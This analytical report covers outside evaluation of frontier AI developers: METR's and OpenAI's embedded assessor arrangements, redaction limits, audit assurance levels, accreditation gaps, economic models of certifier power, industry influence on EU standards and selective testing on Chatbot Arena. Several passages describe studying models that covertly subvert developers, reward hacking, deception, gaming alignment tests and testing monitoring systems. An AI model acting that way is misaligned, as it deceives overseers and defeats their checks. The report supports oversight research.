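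Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it does not reveal the removed information. But Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, as EconoTimes notes.

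### What METR could and could not publish

In May 2026, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's report did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

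For a later, deeper assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic provided free tokens for the analysis but did not pay METR.

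Readers can see only part of the basis for METR's judgments about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those judgments, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

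The redaction right described in this report is also broader than the one in the October announcement, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had started work two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. If so, the narrower categories in the announcement have not yet been tested on this scale.

Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Deeper access may make redaction a bigger problem, since an evaluator who sees more confidential information has more that it cannot publish.

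METR has published at least one finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That METR published this is some evidence that Anthropic has no veto over what it publishes, but METR can't enforce the threshold.

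### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will investigate whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

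METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027. Transluce's staff can see raw chains of thought, records of earlier tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report its requests and any that OpenAI refuses.

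Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders can't rely much on an assessment written mainly for the developer.

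| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff and time | Six staff on site | Six staff for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
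| Limits on publication | No veto | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
| Comment on redactions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI has no general right to suppress an unwelcome report. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Transluce has editorial control of its text. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models works like a veto over that subject. This matters because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The full Transluce report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read it.

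The rule on conversations also restricts what the public can learn. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The employee must also be on a list OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

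Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised, while Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer.

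OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles for assessors' work that the company published in September, along with four areas for them to examine, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers give software makers the same chance, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reasoning also applies when assessors find a way around a model's safeguards. It is weaker when they find that the company's tests are poor, because a delay then mainly spares the company embarrassment and lets it launch a product in the meantime.

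### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can trust an audit. The levels grade the audit rather than the company's safety, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The authors consider this the most advanced practice at the time they wrote, and count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on what the company says and examine the whole organisation. At levels 3 and 4 the auditor assumes still less, and at level 4 can rule out serious deception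 by the company. Neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

No one is responsible for assigning these levels, so any placement is rough. METR's work at Anthropic has features of level 2, since it combined internal data with interviews and looked beyond a single model. The Transluce pilot looks closer to level 1 because it was short and covered a handful of models. In both cases the evaluators depend on the developer to show them the right records, so neither could rule out deliberate concealment.

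The paper also surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found seven weaknesses. Public reporting was sparse, and some system cards did not name the evaluators. Evaluators had only shallow access. Methods varied in quality, and neither companies nor evaluators usually published a detailed account of the threats they considered. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts written for each case, with few common standards. They assessed systems at a single point in time and often got no new access when the company updated its system. They concentrated on models and paid little attention to how companies make decisions about safety. Finally, only a few developers took part, all voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

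The new agreements ease several of these problems. METR, Apollo and Transluce have deeper access, can examine more than a finished model, and can tell the public about the restrictions they work under. There are still no common standards, as the differences between two developers' terms show. Assessors also still depend on the developer's goodwill, because the developer picks them. METR has no fee at stake, so it may find it easier than a commercial firm to publish bad news, but it would lose its access to Anthropic if the company ended the arrangement.

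Evaluators need competence as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator often cannot check the first one's work, because repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which developers of closed models rarely hand over.

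### The missing accreditor

When BSI certifies a company, a customer who has never heard of BSI can rely on the accreditor's judgment of BSI. No accreditor has checked whether METR or Apollo is competent to judge a frontier model, whether it is impartial, or whether another evaluator would have reached the same verdict. Their standing rests on their published work and their own policies on money and conflicts of interest. The government institutes answer to ministers or to Congress, but no outside body accredits their tests of frontier models either.

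Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. They want the programme overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to supervise accounting firms after the collapse of Enron. The overseer would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say on its standards. Others propose that governments license private certifiers directly.

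Evaluators have begun to standardize how they report their working conditions. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which lets readers compare one engagement with another. But Transluce fills in the form itself, so in ISO/IEC's terms the result is a declaration, not a certification.

The UK government has focused on the people who assess AI systems. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assessors, and guidance on the information they should be able to see. These could later support the certification or registration of individual professionals, as happens in accounting. But a qualified assessor can still work for an organisation with a conflict of interest, so firms would still need accreditation.

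All this may be premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the science of losing control of AI is so young. Companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because it learned in training to do well on them. OpenAI told NPR, more narrowly, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

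The order of events in management certification supports Cotra's view. ISO and the IEC wrote the requirements for companies first and the requirements for their auditors nineteen months later, and only then could an accreditor test a certifier against both. Today, an accreditor of frontier evaluators would have no agreed method to test them on, and might end up rewarding tidy paperwork. Even without settled science, though, an accreditor could already check who funds an evaluator, whether its staff hold shares in the developer, how well it protects secrets, and whether its published conclusions match its full findings. The last check matters most where the developer has removed the evidence from the published version, because an accreditor bound to secrecy could still read it.

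## Why does power gather around the body that sets the test criteria?

Frontier evaluators have no accreditor above them, so they compete for acceptance by developers and officials. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described this contest in September, when few people in Washington expected Congress to act soon. The candidates included the existing safety groups and contractors such as Booz Allen, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Whoever wins may be hard to displace, because several mechanisms strengthen a body that others already rely on, though each depends on conditions that may not hold.

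### The case for a single body

A single set of criteria is useful because buyers can compare results and developers avoid paying for the same test repeatedly. If three certifiers each required their own $1 million cyberattack test, sharing one result would save a developer $2 million. Fewer outsiders would also hold confidential details of unreleased models, and no company could shop around for a lenient test.

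The body that writes a standard doesn't have to issue the certificates. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) points out that ISO writes the quality-management standard ISO 9001, while several firms, including the Big Four accountants, sell certificates against it. Comparable results require common criteria, so the body that writes the criteria is harder to replace than any one certifier.

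### Recognition

A certification mark is worth more to a seller when more buyers, insurers and courts know it. Each seller that adopts the mark makes it more familiar, which gives the next seller a reason to adopt it. Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, covers 96% of the American dishwasher market, according to figures that Asseyer and Weksler cite. At that level, a shopper may wonder what is wrong with a dishwasher that lacks the label. A rival label would start out unknown, so manufacturers would have little reason to pay for it even if its test were better.

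Recognition gives no power if the people who choose a product ignore the mark. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reports that most patients don't know hospital report cards exist. A mark also matters less to buyers who can judge for themselves, such as a large bank that runs its own tests before buying an AI system.

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, observes that specialist AI auditors have not yet built the reputation of the established audit firms (Langenbucher 2026, in *AI Gatekeepers*). The first widely recognised AI certifier could therefore be a firm known for accounting, whether or not it is the best at testing models.

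### Lizzeri's model of a sole certifier

A certifier can profit from being recognized even when its certificate contains almost no information. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, under certain assumptions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

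A simple case shows how. Each seller has one good, and its quality is the amount a buyer would pay if the buyer knew everything about it. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The case needs these assumptions:

- Sellers know the quality of their own goods, and buyers know only the overall spread.
- An unsold good is worth nothing to its seller.
- Buyers compete, so the price equals the quality they expect.
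- There is one certifier, whose costs are zero. It announces a flat fee and what it will reveal before sellers decide whether to apply.
- Buyers can see whether a good has a certificate, and treat goods without one as worth 0.

Without a certifier, buyers would expect average quality and every seller would receive 1/2. Now a certifier offers a certificate that reveals only that the seller bought it, and charges 1/2. A seller who refuses gets 0, and a seller who pays gets a price of 1/2 minus the fee of 1/2, which is also 0. No seller gains by refusing, so all of them can be expected to pay. (At a fee of 0.49, they would strictly prefer to.) Since all sellers certify, the average certified good is worth 1/2, and buyers are right to pay that. The certifier collects 1/2 per good, which is the entire gain from trade and all that sellers used to earn, while buyers learn nothing about quality.

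The result depends on how buyers regard a good without a certificate. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows that buyers' suspicion can be rational. If only a seller with quality of exactly 0 goes without a certificate, buyers are right to expect a quality of 0 when they see none. It is also possible that nobody buys certificates and buyers regard an uncertified good as average, in which case no seller has a reason to pay for an empty certificate. The certifier therefore needs to be established before it can charge for one.

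Sellers with good alternatives also limit what the certifier can take. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, give a general formula for its maximum profit per good:

average of (q − r)

Here q is the value to the buyer and r is the most the seller could get without a certificate. In the simple case r is 0, so the average is 1/2. If a seller could get 80% of the value by keeping the good, q − r would be 0.2q, and the maximum would fall to 0.1. An AI developer has such alternatives if it can use a model internally or sell it in a country where nobody asks for a certificate.

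Pollrich and Strausz also examine rules on how certifiers charge, such as requiring the same flat fee whatever the result. In their model, these rules make the market less transparent without reducing the certifier's profit, because the certifier can compensate by changing what it discloses. It can do this only if it controls disclosure, so a regulator worried about a certifier's power should examine what the certificate must reveal at least as closely as the form of the fee.

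### If sellers are unsure of their own quality

Lizzeri assumes that sellers know exactly what they are selling. AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but OpenAI was at first unsure whether Astra had reached its Critical threshold. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), the certifier in Lizzeri's model would earn nothing if sellers knew no more than buyers. Refusing a test would then no longer suggest that the seller had something to hide.

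The certifier can profit again if buyers can't see who took the test and sellers may hide a bad score. Buyers then suspect that a seller without a published score is hiding a bad one. Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that a certification industry's profits do not show that its information benefits anyone.

Celik and Strausz study the intermediate case, in which sellers know only part of their products' quality. Their sole certifier gets sellers to reveal all they know but limits new testing. It can do this by selling the same empty certificate, which involves no test, at many prices, so that paying more signals greater confidence in the product. In their worked example, where the quantity sold also varies, the certifier earns 1/4 by selling an empty certificate at one price and 1/3 by selling it at a range of prices. Full testing would raise the total gain from trade to 1/2 and is free in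 the model. The certifier still doesn't test, because sellers with strong products would choose a cheap certificate that came with a real test, expecting to do well, and the certifier would then have to lower its top prices.

This result is more worrying for AI than Lizzeri's, because the public most needs new evidence about what AI systems can do. But the economic model describes a certifier that maximises profit and a product that affects only its buyer. A nonprofit certifier, or one that tests for harm to people other than the buyer, would have different incentives.

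A vague certificate does not prove that the certifier is exploiting anyone. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public may also prefer broad grades, because more sellers then agree to take part. Asseyer and Weksler find that a profit-seeking certifier may choose a more precise test than a regulator who wants an informed market would. In their model, sellers start out uninformed, and the certifier can charge a high fee for a precise test, which only some of them pay.

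Certification can also lead sellers to improve quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier's presence raises it, though not as far as full information would. A certificate that revealed nothing about safety would give a developer no reason to make its model safer.

### What changes when certifiers compete

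Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the simple case, suppose a second certifier offers to publish each good's quality for 0.1. The seller of a good with quality 0.9 would keep 0.8 instead of nothing, and every seller whose good is above 0.1 gains by switching. The goods left with the first certifier are worth 0.05 on average, so buyers will no longer pay 1/2 for a good with its mark. The two certifiers can then undercut each other until the fee is close to the cost of the test.

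Real competition among certifiers may work less well. Dranove and Jin note that sellers can shop around, especially when nobody sees their failed applications. If sellers publish only their best rating, published ratings will be too high on average even when every certifier is unbiased. The economist Roland Strausz also argues, on theoretical grounds, that honest certification itself favours concentration.

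### Fixed costs

If a standard cost every developer $5 million a year to meet, including staff, computing power, secure facilities and the certifier's fee, a company with $50 million in sales would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance, which could be its entire profit. A company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.05%. If stricter requirements doubled the cost, those shares would rise to 20% and 0.1%. The large company might welcome the change, since an extra $5 million is a cheap way to weaken a competitor.

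The disadvantage shrinks if the cost rises with a company's size, or if small companies are exempt. Revenue can be a poor guide to what a company can afford. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars to train a frontier model may have almost no sales, but $5 million is small compared with its computing bill. The burden is heavier for smaller companies that adapt existing models, if the standard covers them.

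Certifiers have fixed costs too. Suppose a secure site and a set of test environments cost $20 million a year, however many models are tested. A certifier with ten customers needs $2 million from each to cover that, while a newcomer with two needs $10 million from each. The larger certifier doesn't have this advantage on costs that grow with use, such as tokens. A small certifier can compete if running the tests becomes the main expense, or if a government institute lets anyone use its test environments.

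### Access to unreleased models

Anyone can pay to use a model once it is on sale, but the developer decides who gets access to it before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model.

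Apollo has an interest in this argument as one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, but METR's experience supports it. METR needed evidence from outside Anthropic's risk report to agree with the report's conclusion. If inside access is necessary, the few organisations that have it gain experience that others can't, and developers will probably find it easier to invite them back than to admit someone new.

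Access gives an evaluator an advantage over other evaluators but little power over the developer, and the evaluator may soften a finding to keep that access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman goes through the gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for working conditions, one by one and argues that it cannot address this influence.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators get the same level of access as a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering finding. Some signatories lead organisations that would receive this access. But the letter also asks each developer to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements,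 which would stop any one organisation from becoming the only informed outsider. A legal right of access would go further, because a developer could not withdraw it.

### Scarce evaluators

Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned to do it at the companies that build these models. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to the work. A certifier that hires these specialists leaves fewer for its competitors and for any accreditor that might supervise it.

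The shortage doesn't extend to AI auditing in general. Langenbucher lists many firms that check companies' AI systems, including specialists in bias audits and in compliance for insurers. These firms and contractors like Booz Allen could move into frontier testing if there were enough paid work. Well-documented tests would also help, because staff could run them without being able to invent them. Until the shortage eases, control over a small group of specialists gives a certifier power that a competitor can't get just by spending money.

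### Legal force

A certificate becomes much more valuable when the law requires it for market entry or when it offers its holders protection in court. Legal scholars call this kind of advantage a "regulatory licence", a term Langenbucher uses in discussing credit rating agencies. Several US laws once relied on the agencies' ratings, so bond issuers had a reason to buy a rating even if investors doubted its accuracy.

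After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had federal agencies remove certain references to credit ratings from their rules. Langenbucher reports that the ratings market is still an oligopoly and that bond issuers still pay for their own ratings. Private contracts and parts of the international banking rules also still refer to ratings. Removing the legal force of a certifier's decisions may therefore do little once everyone is used to relying on them. It is easier to prevent this dependence at the start, by letting companies prove compliance in other ways or choose among several certifiers. But the alternative has to be practical, and the EU's option to comply without following its official standards may not be.

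### Who falls under the rules

A standard needs a threshold for which companies or models it covers, which might be based on revenue, the computing power used in training or what a model can do. A body that sets both the criteria and the threshold can choose which companies bear the cost. In the hypothetical case, the company with $50 million in sales would be exempt if the threshold were $100 million in revenue, but if it were $40 million, meeting the standard would cost the company a tenth of its revenue. Control of the threshold is one of the powers at stake in SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

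The standards body lacks this power if a statute fixes which models are exempt, or if an independent authority must approve any change. An exemption also may not help a company. If hospitals and insurers come to treat uncertified models as unsafe, an exempt company must either pay for a certificate anyway or lose those customers. Lizzeri's result depends on this suspicion of uncertified products, which a legal exemption doesn't remove.

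### Two different harms

A powerful certifier can exploit everyone it judges by charging high fees or selling certificates that contain little information. Large and small developers both lose, and their customers may too. This is the harm in Lizzeri's model, which has no incumbents or newcomers.

Incumbents can also use the certifier against their rivals. They might press for an expensive requirement that they already meet, or for a test that suits their own kind of model. The certifier may earn nothing from this and may charge low fees. Incumbents would complain about the first harm but support the rules that cause this one. Courts have dealt with similar exclusion in other industries.

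A certifier can charge excessive fees or shut out competitors, and a remedy for one harm can make the other worse. If the developers who pay the fees also govern the certifier, they are unlikely to overcharge themselves, but the largest of them can use its rules to keep out newcomers. A profit-seeking certifier with no ties to any developer has little reason to exclude a paying customer but a strong reason to raise its fees. Making the certifier a nonprofit helps with excessive fees, but doesn't by itself stop its members from writing rules that only they can afford to meet.

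### How companies capture a certifier

Capture means steering a standards body, certifier or regulator toward the interests of the companies it judges. Sometimes this hurts rivals of the companies doing the steering. It can also make the tests too lenient for every developer, at the public's expense. A certifier that overcharges all developers is abusing its power, but it has not been captured, because the developers aren't steering it.

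The most obvious route to power is money. A certifier with many clients normally has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it can gain by pleasing one of them. Langenbucher notes that this restraint fails when one client pays a large share of the fees, or when outsiders can't detect the certifier's mistakes. Both conditions are likely in frontier AI because there are few developers and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

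Some certifiers even profit from a reputation for leniency. Dranove and Jin give the example of US garages that inspect car emissions, which can attract more drivers by passing cars easily. Many motor vehicle departments respond by checking the inspectors anonymously. Anonymous checks would be hard to copy for frontier models, because the tester usually knows whose model it is.

An evaluator's funding can also come from a competitor of the company under review. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements don't show whether it does. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels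 that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

Staff can connect a certifier to a developer without any payment between the two organisations. AEF-1 covers only whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses job offers and recent employment. Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosures that one member of its team assessing Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist would not have revealed those talks, because the team could still truthfully answer "no" on simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

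Family ties raise similar doubts. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

Information is a third route, because a regulator that learns about new models mainly from developers will tend to see problems as the developers describe them, even if everyone is honest. One White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise in AI. Abdu and Jacobs worry that relying on such expertise moves decisions away from specialists in fields such as privacy and civil rights. They also note that companies use evaluations to market their products and to argue for or against regulation. A certifier can resist this influence if it has its own researchers and enough access to test models directly.

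The last route, a shared outlook, is the hardest to detect. People who trained together and move between the same organisations may come to agree on which risks matter and which evidence counts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. In this network, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement between oil companies and their inspectors.

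Bak-Coleman's evidence establishes the ties but doesn't show that they changed any finding. METR, for instance, published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own warning threshold. It also isn't clear whether a shared outlook would make evaluators harsher or more lenient. Bak-Coleman regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, and evaluators who take them seriously may judge developers more harshly than he would. They could still favour the largest developers unintentionally, by supporting expensive precautions against catastrophe that smaller companies can't afford.

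## Do developers already shape the tests they are judged by?

Like Bak-Coleman's map of ties among evaluators, most evidence on developers' power over testing doesn't establish influence. Counting a company's employees on a committee shows that the company is present, but to show influence, a researcher must find a decision that would have gone differently without the company. A measured advantage, such as a higher score than a model deserves, proves neither presence nor influence, because a company can gain from rules it had no part in writing. Researchers have documented presence well and measured an advantage on one prominent leaderboard, but they know much less about influence over particular decisions.

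### Who sits on the EU's committee

*Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) lists 143 people it identified as members of JTC 21, the EU's committee on AI standards. Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, 13 (9%) came from civil society, and the remaining 29 were outside all these groups. Because the committee's membership is secret, the report found most of the names on LinkedIn, by searching for variations of "JTC21" and adding people whom other users' posts clearly described as members. A few more came from sources such as conference profiles.

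The list is incomplete, since the Commission, which can see the register, put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members and all 143 people on the list belonged, the share from corporations and consultancies was between 39% and about 68%, depending on whether none or all of the other 57 came from business. Consultants may also have more reason than civil servants to mention their committee work online, which could bias the list, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

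The consultants also affect the headline figure. They need not disclose their clients, so nobody can tell how many speak for technology companies. Without them, corporations held 38% of the identified seats. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. The count therefore supports the claim that business is the largest group more strongly than the claim that a few technology giants outnumber everyone else.

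Some national standards bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. These membership figures are more reliable, and they matter more to the outcome because the national bodies cast the votes.

| Committee | Basis of the count | Business | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 people found online | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France | Published list | More than half | 18% | 4% |
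| UK | Published list of 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | Published list of 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer people than Philips has branches on the list |

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that experts from civil society were clearly more numerous than in work on other product-safety laws.

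Thirteen months later, the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and the committee published the results only internally, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, since membership may have changed and a self-employed consultant whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted under consultancies could have ticked "independent". The published summary of the European Ombudsman's decision in November 2026 notes the Commission's efforts to involve civil society but doesn't settle which count is right.

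### What companies won and lost in the committee

Counting members doesn't show whose views prevail, partly because few members do the drafting. One officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafting and at most five write anything. Another expert described hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend the same company's comments.

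Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but can influence it beforehand. These accounts come from people who attended the meetings, though several are anonymous and the minutes that could confirm their accounts are secret.

The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how a company manages AI. An expert who sat on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, described a big push from the US and large technology companies to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations, whereas the Act deals with products. The committee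 eventually went through the text line by line and kept only what fitted.

The companies mostly lost on content, both in the committee and with the Commission. ETUC reported in September 2025 that JTC 21 had voted 21 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly, but that vote doesn't change the standard's status under the Act.

The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies may have wanted delays to keep the work at the international level, but the group offers no document showing this. Companies could also have caused the delay by sincerely arguing for a standard they already followed.

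Companies also gain from writing the first draft. More than a third of the standards in progress at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Of the seven ISO/IEC standards for which the committee listed an editor, six had one from a company. According to the expert on both committees, nobody on the international committee had challenged its definition of risk, which would have let a firm weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. JTC 21 had to take up the problem later. This is mixed evidence of corporate influence, because ISO/IEC expects all its standards to use that definition, so no technology company needed to insert it.

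### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that has ranked language models since 2023, offers much better evidence of advantage. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π such that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

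On the site's scale, a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of battles, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

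"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model at once and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Part of the evidence came from the hidden models' own answers about their identity, which aren't always reliable.

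Choosing the best of many versions helps a developer in two ways. The top-scoring version may please the site's visitors more, and it may also have been lucky, because each score rests on a limited number of votes. If a developer enters 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of plus or minus 20 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the second test doesn't establish that one version was better. Together, the two tests show that a developer allowed to pick the higher score can rank several places higher.

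The estimate for larger numbers of versions is less clear because one passage gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

### Who gets the data

A developer that hosts its own model receives every request visitors send to the model and can use those requests for training. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of battles to estimate how much of this data it had received. OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, accounted for 29.7%. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%.

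A developer whose model ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or ask the site for a 20% sample. The totals also reflect how many models each company entered, so they don't prove favouritism by themselves. The differences in how often models appeared are harder to explain, because the site had committed in December 2024 to a consistent rate.

The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, and officially listed only 47 as retired. The practice affected 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of open-weight ones, which is only a moderate difference.

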